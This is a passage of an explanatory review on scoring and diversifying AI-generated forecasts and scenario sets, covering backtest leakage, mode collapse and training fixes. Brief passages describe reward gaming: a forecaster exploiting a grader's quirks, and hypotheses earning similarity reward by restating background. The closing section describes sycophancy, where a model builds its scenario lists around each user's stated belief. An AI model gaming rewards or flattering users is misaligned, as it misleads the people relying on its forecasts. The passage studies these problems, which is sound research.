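Chandak and colleagues, who trained a small model on forecasting questions from the news, avoid a fixed list by asking for a single guess. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model answers with a name and a probability q, and its score is

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is right
- −q² if it is wrong

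Higher scores are better. The formula reverses the sign of the Brier score and adds a constant, assuming that every other name has a probability of zero. If a forecaster gives probability q to a name whose true chance is p, the expected score is 2pq − q². This peaks at p² when q = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the most likely name and stating its probability honestly.

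Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is technically wrong, since a forecaster may believe several answers are possible, and they leave the scoring of several guesses to later work. This is a serious gap for possibility sets, because a model that assigns 50% to RK and 40% to PW gets the same score as one that assigns 50% to RK and omits PW.

Free-text answers also need a rule for what counts as correct. In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the true answer and the forecaster's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, so "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Hinton". Chandak and colleagues used one matching model in training and another in the final test, so that the forecaster couldn't score well by exploiting the first model's quirks. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found them right at least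 95% of the time. These were short answers, mostly names and places. Scenarios are much harder to match, because one can be right about the canal and wrong about the insurers.

A proper score can also discourage guessing during training. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the score above, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess at a low probability adds very little to the score. They then added one point for a correct answer, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The best q is still p, because the extra point doesn't depend on q.

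The final test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The trained model, with eight billion parameters, scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger open model. It also named the right answer more often than Qwen3 235B, though several other large models were more accurate. This is good evidence that training can improve a model's best guess and its confidence in that guess, but it doesn't show that the model would write a better list.

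### Hits and near misses

If the set has no probabilities, the evaluator can check whether what happened is on the list. The hit rate within k guesses is the share of questions for which at least one of the first k guesses is right. The model's original canal list was RK, RK reworded, PK, CW and RW, so the list has no hit within five guesses when PW happens.

Scoring a set by the distance to its closest member gives credit for near misses. Suppose the evaluator counts how many of the two states are wrong. PK is right about the canal and CW is right about the insurers, so the smallest distance is one state out of two. But RW, which can't happen, is just as close, because the insurers leave in that scenario too.

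Lists score better on both measures just by being longer. If the five admissible scenarios are equally likely, a random list of two scenarios hits 40% of the time and a random list of four hits 80% of the time. Adding a scenario also never increases the distance between the outcome and the closest scenario on the list. In the canal table, every other combination is within one state of PK or CW, so any list that includes both gets at least a near miss.

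Vague scenarios have a similar effect. "Traffic through the canal is restricted" fits PK, PW, CK and CW, so it counts as a hit in four of the five admissible cases. The company learns nothing from it about insurance and little about how many ships to reroute.

Fixing the number of guesses solves the first problem, provided that everyone counts guesses in the same way. To prevent vagueness, the evaluator can require each scenario to give the state of the canal and of the insurers on a particular date, and reject any that doesn't. The evaluator can also compare the list with the outcomes of other, similar closures, since a list that fits those equally well is probably too vague. Requiring probabilities also helps limit the list's length, because the probability given to each added scenario has to come from the others.

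### Training a model to spread its guesses

Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, trained models to produce sets of forecasts. Their method, SCATTER, asks for ten hypotheses about a news question. During training, the model writes five such sets for each question, and each set earns a reward with three parts:

- Validity: each hypothesis gets its embedding similarity to the closest event that really happened, and the scores are averaged.
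- Diversity within the set: hypotheses earn more for being far apart.
- Diversity between sets: a set earns more if its hypotheses have no close match in the other four.

Similarity to real events also scales both diversity rewards, so irrelevant text gets little reward for being different. Chang and colleagues use "validity" to mean resemblance to what happened, which is narrower than membership of the admissible set, so a possible future that didn't occur gets a low score.

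They tested the models on 456 questions about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 16 times. The paper labels the result "Pass@16", but with ten hypotheses in each answer it allows 160 guesses. A model judge decided whether any guess matched a real event. Results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, were:

| Training | Hit within 10 guesses | Hit within 160 guesses | Distinct, relevant guesses among the 160 |
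|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 6.0% | 25.9% | about 8 |
| Rewarded for validity only | 11.8% | 25.7% | about 1 |
| SCATTER | 8.6% | 30.3% | about 15 |

In the first row, the untrained model's hit rate more than quadrupled just because it had more guesses. A hit rate can also hide a lack of variety. In the second row, the model trained on validity alone did best with ten guesses, although it wrote almost the same thing every time. With 160 guesses, SCATTER scored hits on about 20 more of the 456 questions than the untrained model did.

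The gain looks much larger when hits are defined by embedding similarity. With a similarity threshold of 0.8, the hit rate within 160 guesses rose from 20.6% to 41.9%. That test used the same embedding model as the training reward. Chang and colleagues repeated it with two other embedding models, and SCATTER still did better, but the untrained model's hit rate was 6% with one and 47% with the other. An embedding hit rate is so sensitive to the choice of embedding model that it is useful for comparing models under identical conditions but is a poor measure of how often a model foresees events.

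On a second dataset of 90 questions, the hit rate within ten guesses rose after training from 4.9% to 16.3% when scored by embedding, but fell from 15.0% to 9.7% when scored by the judge.

An example in the paper suggests one reason. The question, dated 5 July 2024, was what to expect from talks between Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and Vladimir Putin about Ukraine. None of SCATTER's ten hypotheses mentions Putin. Several repeat the background supplied with the question, such as Orbán calling the war Europe's most important issue and Ukraine's president resisting a ceasefire. Such sentences resemble later news on the same subject, so they can earn a similarity reward without predicting anything, though one example can't show how often this happens.

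### Has the model already seen the answer?

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved, asking them to answer as if from an earlier date. This is called a backtest. It fails if later information leaks in, which can happen through web search, the choice of questions or the model's training data.

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved forecasting questions, with about 100 pages collected for each. With Google's filter, 71% of questions returned at least one page containing major information from after the cutoff date, and 41% returned at least one that gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

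Later information got through in four ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had since been updated with new launches. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news from 2023. Another page was labelled as last updated in 2020 but described Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. The fourth way is harder to filter. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

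El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different groups of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.244 with no pages. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The clean pages barely helped, so some of the benefit that earlier backtests attributed to search may have come from leaks. The average effect of leaks would be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers had chosen questions for which a page revealed the answer.

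Developers can add further protection against leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers: a date filter, a model that looks for leaks in the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on websites used to settle the questions. Chandak and colleagues searched only archived monthly news snapshots, and stopped a month before each question resolved. Even so, more than 40% of the training questions that passed their first filters contained the answer in their own text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

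Choosing backtest questions with hindsight can leak information about the outcomes even if the wording does not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model may infer something about the outcome from the fact that someone asked the question. If a backtest includes a question about whether insurers will withdraw from a particular canal, the model could reasonably treat withdrawal as more likely, because few people would think to ask unless it had happened.

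Leaks through training data are difficult to measure. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this kind of check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the training data ended. The models couldn't have memorised any of the answers, but four of the five still failed the check. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to the end of their training, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

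Zhang and Stadie also show that even a partial memory of an outcome can remove most of a forecast's error. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that happened would be 30%, giving a squared error of 0.49. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth makes it 65%, which cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.1225. To separate memory from recent knowledge, they recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. They used these methods on five models that had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs, so a failed check doesn't make a backtest worthless.

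Models remember many outcomes, though unevenly. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about 1,300 prediction-market questions that had resolved between 2023 and 2025. They scored an accurate memory with correct supporting facts 1 and a wrong one 0, and the averages ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subject. When a model had wrongly remembered the outcomes of similar past events, its forecasts of open questions tended to be worse. But the events in those open questions hadn't happened yet, so they measured the forecasts by their distance from market prices, and a model that was right when the market was wrong would have looked worse.

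### Three wars and a missed shutdown

Polyscene, which builds scenarios from a list of permitted events, produced one of the few whole scenario sets that can be compared with later history. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the situation on 1 January 2021 for six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They allowed up to five events and asked which pairs of countries could end up at war. The program returned eight outcomes, involving five of the 15 possible pairs.

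By 1 January 2026, three of the five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not gone to war, and neither had any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

This result is compatible with a program that adds little to a list of known rivalries. The program's starting data already labelled seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars in 6 of 21 cases, or 29%. Picking five of all 15 at random, which nobody in 2021 would have done, would include them in 66 of 3,003 cases, or 2.2%.

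Hindsight could explain more of it. Abdelwahed and colleagues built the model after the wars had begun, and chose six countries that included everyone who fought in them. They set the thresholds for hostility using news from 2020, which does guard against hindsight, but they also wrote the 65 types of event and the conditions for each. The limit of five events is a less likely explanation because, although they chose it as the smallest that allowed two wars at once, a limit of four gives the same five pairs. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test, which seems right.

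The result also depends on what counts as a match. Each outcome lists all the pairs at war, so "Iran and Israel" means that only those two countries are fighting. But the war in Ukraine continued throughout both of the later conflicts. On a literal reading, only one of the eight outcomes ever described these six countries, the one with only Russia and Ukraine at war. In June 2025 all three pairs were fighting at once, which none of the outcomes described.

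The shipping scenarios had a more obvious gap, because none included a halt in production. For a European manufacturer that receives parts through the Suez Canal, Polyscene returned three outcomes: the route closed, ships diverted, or both. Both happened in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal, but Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count this as a success because they had used the event to set the threshold for a closure. From December 2023, attacks on ships in the Red Sea led container lines to divert, which matches the second outcome. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants after parts or materials arrived late.

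Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the miss to the limit of five events and say that a higher limit could reach a halt. But in their own results, the Suez set still had only three outcomes with a limit of seven. The model's conditions for a halt are probably too strict, since a real factory can stop after one long delay.

Even the successful match had the wrong cause. In Polyscene's scenario, ships diverted because of a blockage that the authorities later cleared, while the real ships were avoiding attacks. A manufacturer that only needed to know how long its parts might take to arrive could still have used the scenario, but one looking for early signs of a diversion would have watched for a blockage instead of attacks.

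### How much can one outcome show?

When PW happens, the freight company learns that PW was possible, so the list definitely omitted a real possibility. It learns much less about the rest of the list. CK may have been an equally serious risk that didn't materialise, and including RK may have been sensible even though the canal never fully reopened. A miss is therefore more informative than a hit, which could come from care or luck.

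Probabilities are just as hard to judge from one case. Even if the model's 10% for "something else" was exactly right, the company would see this result one time in ten. An evaluator needs many forecasts to check calibration, that is, whether events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Calibration also differs from accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than the prediction market but slightly less accurate, as measured by Brier score.

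Hit rates over many cases are more reliable, but they still don't measure coverage. Suppose RK, PK and CW together have a true chance of 90%. Lists like this would hit nine times out of ten while naming only three of the five possibilities. Establishing the 90% would also take many cases. Even with 90 hits in 100 unrelated cases, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The three wars in the Polyscene test aren't three unrelated cases, because the United States joined a conflict that Israel and Iran had already begun.

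Many scenario planners would object to any scoring of this kind. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe scenario planning as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. On this view, a scenario that doesn't happen hasn't failed. Shell's story of the three miracles would score nothing on any measure of accuracy, though it did what the planners wanted. A warning can even look wrong because it prevented the event it describes, as would happen if the freight company showed PW to the insurers and they agreed to stay.

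The objection is a good reason not to rank scenario sets by how many of their scenarios come true, but a weaker reason to excuse a set for omitting something that happened. If planners dismissed every comparison with events, they would never find out that their method keeps missing factory shutdowns.

### When researchers carry out the ideas

Only one future happens, but researchers can test several hypotheses or ideas from the same list. Testing is expensive, so most evaluations rely on expert ratings of untested ideas.

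Si and colleagues ran the best-known study of such ratings in 2024. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas and slightly less feasible. However, the model mostly repeated itself when it wrote 4,000 ideas per topic.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether those ratings would hold up once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement,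 effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

The sample was small, and a project can fail because of how someone carries it out. Random assignment reduces the second concern, since weaker researchers were no more likely to receive the model's ideas. The study is therefore strong evidence that ratings given before an idea is tried can overstate how well it will turn out, and that they do so more for some sources of ideas than for others. However, the study compared individual ideas and didn't test whether a whole list had missed a better one.

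## Why do models return the same few possibilities, and what helps?

When a model receives the same open-ended request many times, most of its replies are alike. Jiang and colleagues sent 100 such requests to 25 models, repeating each request 50 times per model. They then averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of a model's replies to the same request. In 79% of cases, the average was above 0.8.

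The repetition is often obvious to a reader. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also paired replies at random from the whole collection, and these pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The gap between 0.2 and 0.8 does not measure the size of the problem, because a random pair usually answers two different requests, such as one for a metaphor and one for a phone-case advertisement. Those texts differ mainly because their topics do. Two people writing original metaphors about time would probably also score above 0.2. Jiang and colleagues note that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. Replies from 50 people to the same request would be a better baseline.

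Changing the sampling settings helped a little. The share of cases above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61% with a temperature of 2 and min-p, which excludes tokens much less likely than the top one.

Newer models have replaced all 25, but the problem remains. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same solution every time in the sudoku tests. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found similar repetition across 23 models and 13 languages. The strength of the repetition depended much more on how well a model handled the language than on features of the language itself.

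### Would several models do better?

Jiang and colleagues also compared replies from different models. The average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, not far below the similarity within one model. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o opened a product description with the same five words, "Elevate your iPhone with our". The models may have been trained on the same data or on one another's outputs, but companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check.

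Pooling models that most often give the same answers adds no more than asking one of them again. The model in the earlier example answers the canal question with RK 60% of the time, PK 20%, CW 10%, and CK and PW 5% each. Ten separate replies from it cover 67% of the admissible set on average, and so do five from it plus five from another model with the same probabilities. If the second model instead gives CW 60% of the time, PW 20%, RK 10%, and PK and CK 5% each, the ten replies cover 78% on average.

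Terwiesch and colleagues found that mixing models from four companies made product ideas more varied, so pooling them can be worthwhile. The freight company could compare the first few replies from each model before paying for hundreds.

### Where training narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues wanted to find out when post-training narrows a model's answers. They used Olmo 3 because its developers released a version from every stage. Across 15 tasks, with 16 replies per prompt, the average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it.

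Olmo 3 comes in two main forms. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both go through the same three training stages, but with different data. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second stage trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The third stage rewards it for answers that a program can check. The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between replies, as a percentage of the original distance.

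| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Checked answers | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the training data. Think imitated about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources, because the examples also differed in content and Instruct began as a copy of Think taken after Think's first training stage. Both versions ended with about the same diversity, so the broader data seems to have affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost overall.

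A third group of Olmo models skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the original diversity. But they were much less reliable, solving 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Some loss of diversity is an improvement, such as when a model stops proposing the impossible RW, but it is a problem if the model stops proposing CW or CK.

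To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between replies on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all replies and for the correct ones alone. If the distance falls just as much among correct replies, the model has narrowed its range of good answers. If it falls only when wrong replies are included, the model has mainly stopped making varied mistakes.

The share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct replies depended on the task: 83% for instructions with strict format rules, 57–64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming tasks and under 10% for another. The last figure may be too low, because embeddings of ordinary text can miss differences between programs, and a measure of program structure showed that Think's correct solutions were fairly uniform.

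This narrowing also makes repeated answers less informative. On the school maths problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the original model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On questions about popular misconceptions, doing the same lowered every model's accuracy. So if ten replies all give RK, the freight company has little more reason to expect RK than it had after the first reply.

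Nobody can separate the good ideas from the nonsense in scenarios about 2040, so a fall in diversity could mean losing either or both.

### A preference for familiar text

One explanation for the narrowing is that people who rate answers prefer familiar text, even when a less typical answer is just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward for an answer as

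reward = true quality + α ln p

Here p is the probability that the original model gives the answer, used as a proxy for how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias.

Preference training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result is to multiply each p by exp(reward/β) and rescale. Substituting the reward above gives

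new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out in the rescaling. This leaves the original probability raised to a power greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common.

Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This is like lowering the temperature to a third, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. The least common answer drops from one reply in five to one in twenty, although nobody rated it as worse.

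To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that had the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated strength of this effect, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

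This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but some of that preference may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The estimate also doesn't measure how much the range of answers narrows, because it uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Typicality bias also can't explain losses that occur before preference training. Think lost 62% of its diversity while being trained to imitate examples. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on Tulu 3, another open model, the diversity score for poems fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after this stage and 11% after preference training. The bias could explain only the second, smaller drop.

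### Asking for answers with probabilities

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, for example "Tell me five jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The user can also restrict the request to answers below a probability threshold, such as 10%. Lower thresholds produced more varied text.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model still gives its most typical response, but the typical response to such a request is a spread of answers. In creative writing, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

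| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories.

The gain extends beyond wording and style. On 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 right answers, the method covered more of the right answers than the alternatives did, and almost all of its answers were correct. But the basic version lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided this loss when they were asked to reason first or to continue with further lists.

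Asking for probabilities helped less in a later test. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers to simple questions within 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. The researchers left the method out of their main experiments because it did no better than the simpler request.

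Both studies used models that newer ones have replaced, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in the original study. Larger models gained more, so the method may work better on current ones, but this is a guess. The advice to ask for many answers in one reply has better support than the rest.

These results also qualify the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. They reached it after turning off Think's written reasoning and finding that variety didn't return, but they didn't try asking for lists. On Tulu 3, asking for a list with probabilities kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for single requests.

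### Describing a spread and producing one

A model that gives the same answer every time may still be able to describe the alternatives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

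The error here is total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between two sets of probabilities. If the correct probabilities are 70% for A and 30% for B, always answering A gives an error of (0.30 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.30, and a perfect match gives 0. Over five such tasks, eight ways of asking for one answer at a time had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or for the probabilities brought the error down to 0.03.

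Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks, the top two tokens' scores differed by more than 14, which at a temperature of 1 makes the first token at least e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Since temperature divides the gap, it would have to be at least 14 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 16.5, but the highest setting available was 2.

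The error of 0.03 may overstate what the model knows, because the prompt stated the target and the model had to do little more than repeat it. A test on 100 American survey questions is more convincing because the model had to supply the percentages itself. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, its combined answers differed from the real survey results by 0.46. When they asked it for the percentages directly, the error was 0.22. Asking directly also worked better on the 25 questions where the model's direct estimates were worst.

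Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in their study of airports. The model named only two airports across 300 separate requests for one destination, but it named about 35 in response to a single request for probabilities.

This is a reason for the freight company to ask for a spread of scenarios instead of counting separate replies. A model that returns RK a hundred times may still assign PW a sensible probability when asked for a distribution. But the survey questions came with a fixed list of options, and a model that has to write the list itself can still leave out PW.

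When a user needs separate replies, for example to simulate different people, rewording the request can help. Jang and colleagues changed the order of the survey options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, which reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36. On open-ended tasks, rephrasing alone raised the entropy of four small open models' answers by 0.98, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7 (e^0.98). Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

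GPT-4o is an old model, and most of the paper's comparisons before and after post-training use models with seven or eight billion parameters. In all three model families tested, the version trained to follow instructions was worse at sampling than its base model. The base models weren't reliable either, so instruction training seems to worsen an existing weakness.

### Rewarding different answers

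With prompting, each user has to know how to ask for variety. Developers can instead change post-training so that models give varied answers by default. The tests of this approach described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading models of late 2026.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called DARLING. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and a classifier decides which have the same meaning. Each reply's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning.

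In the canal list, each of the two RK scenarios differs from three of the other four, so it keeps 75% of its quality score. PK, CW and RW each differ from all the others, so they keep their full scores. Only a low quality score would therefore discourage the model from proposing RW.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Version | Distinct meanings in ten replies | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate for answer quality |
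|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Rewarded for quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Rewarding quality alone removed more than half of the distinct meanings, while the word-based measure barely changed. DARLING's gain is therefore in distinct meanings, though on this model it mostly prevented a loss. On Llama 3.3 70B, distinct meanings rose from 2.95 to 4.26. The reward and test classifiers were trained on the same human labels, which may have made the gain look larger. Newer models have since replaced both Llama models.

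*Forty Shades of Blue* retested DARLING and found drops in accuracy that these quality scores don't reflect. After Qwen3-8B was trained with DARLING on the original kind of data, its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.9% on school maths and from 82% to 55% on a test of general knowledge. Its average over seven tests hardly changed because it improved on others. With a different mix of training data, the average fell by five points. The researchers who ran the retest have a competing method, but a developer would still want to check for losses like these.

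### Giving each strategy its share

Another approach divides the requests among several modes, which are distinct ways of answering. Suppose a problem has two strategies. One works 20% of the time and the other never does, but the user doesn't know which is which. With ten attempts split evenly between them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. If the model instead picks one strategy at random and uses it for all ten attempts, the chance is (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 45%.

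In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on arithmetic puzzles solved by two search methods. The models often used just one method on a given puzzle, even when the training data contained equal amounts of both. The researchers then trained a separate model for each method, or one model with a label for each, and split the attempts evenly between the two methods. With 1,024 attempts, separate models solved up to 8% more puzzles, and up to 20% more of those that suited only one method. On harder reasoning problems, 256 attempts with this approach did as well as 1,024 from a model trained in the usual way.

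This improves coverage because the model finds solutions it would otherwise miss, but accuracy on a single attempt was about the same or slightly lower. The models were older and had up to seven billion parameters. The method works best when someone can name the strategies in advance. Wu and colleagues could group the training examples automatically, but the examples were maths problems with checkable answers. Complexity-stratified prompting, which improved some models' coverage in HypoSpace, uses a similar idea without any training.

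*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a training method that rewards a model for answering differently in each of several roles. The prompt identifies each role only by number ("You are role 1", "You are role 2") and doesn't specify how the answers should differ. After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 replies, up from about 18. With the same role numbers, the untrained model gave much less varied answers than the trained one, so a user can't get the full effect by copying the prompt.

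The gains varied widely between tasks. Diversity here is the average embedding distance, and each task has its own quality scale.

| Task | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| NoveltyBench, with written reasoning | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Hypotheses from a dataset | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
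| Ideas for the next research paper | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The last two tasks are the closest to producing a set of possibilities. The hypotheses became much more varied and lost a little quality, but the research ideas lost a similar amount of quality and barely became more varied. With written reasoning, quality on NoveltyBench fell by nearly a third. The embedding distance there was 0.80, which is so large for replies to the same prompt that some may have been off topic.

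The paper's broader claim that MoDA improves quality is based largely on the model's average score on seven general tests, which rose from 63% to 73%. The model took those tests without role numbers and gave one answer at a time, so they show that training didn't damage its ordinary abilities but don't measure the quality of the varied answers. Apart from the shades of blue, the paper gives little evidence about coverage, since it mostly measures differences in meaning.

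### Keeping the variety from early training

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to stop post-training from narrowing the subjects a model writes about. They added short labels, such as a topic, a place or the people involved, to the text used in early training. The model learned to write a label first, then text to match. In post-training, it was trained to write answers that matched labels, but not to choose the labels, so its choice of labels should stay as varied as before.

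They tested this on stories beginning "Once upon a time" by measuring the entropy of features such as the setting and the main character's name. A model with 2.5 billion parameters scored 8.56 before ordinary post-training and 6.88 after it. With the labels, the final score was 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap between those two scores. The gain is in the stories' content, though the same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the training labels and judged the stories. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary training at every model size. The main drawback is that developers have to add the labels before early training. Adding them only in post-training closed much less of the gap.

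Springer and colleagues also compared older Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were more varied before post-training but generally less varied after it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research. If this pattern continues, variety will be easier to restore in the small models used to test a remedy than in leading ones.

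### How much variety is right?

More variety isn't always better. A model that gives every canal scenario equal probability is very diverse, but it overstates the chance of the unlikely ones. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with a target population by the chance that two random answers match:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two target answers match

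Suppose experts give a 50% chance to reopened, 25% to partly open and 25% to closed. Two answers drawn at random from this distribution match with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. A model that gives the same outcomes 90%, 5% and 5% has a match probability of 0.815. The ratio of the model's match probability to the experts' is 2.2, so the model is too narrow. A model that gives each outcome a third has a ratio of 0.9 and is slightly too spread out.

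On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to it, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before improving again. On programming tasks, two models started out less varied than humans and two more varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

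So supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards its examples, which doesn't always narrow it. This fits the large loss Karouzos and colleagues saw when Think imitated only two other models. Skobelev and colleagues used models with only two to four billion parameters, but their explanation doesn't depend on size.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, because the ratio measures only the amount of spread, not coverage or quality. If the model put 50% on closed and 25% on each of the other outcomes, the ratio would be exactly 1, even though the model had ranked the wrong outcome as most likely.

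The method also needs a collection of answers to use as its target. Surveys provide thousands of answers to the same question, and programming sites provide thousands of accepted solutions. The freight company has no such collection for its canal, and training on experts' scenarios would teach the model to miss whatever possibilities the experts missed.

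## How does a user's stated belief change the possibilities a model offers?

Suppose two managers at the freight company ask a model for canal scenarios. One writes that the canal will surely reopen soon, and the other that it will surely stay closed. A model with mode collapse gives both managers RK, whatever they believe. A sycophantic model adapts to each manager's belief, giving the first a list built around RK and the second a list built around CW.

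Sycophancy can leave a diversity score unchanged or even raise it. If an evaluator pools the two managers' lists, the combined list looks varied even though each manager saw a narrow one.

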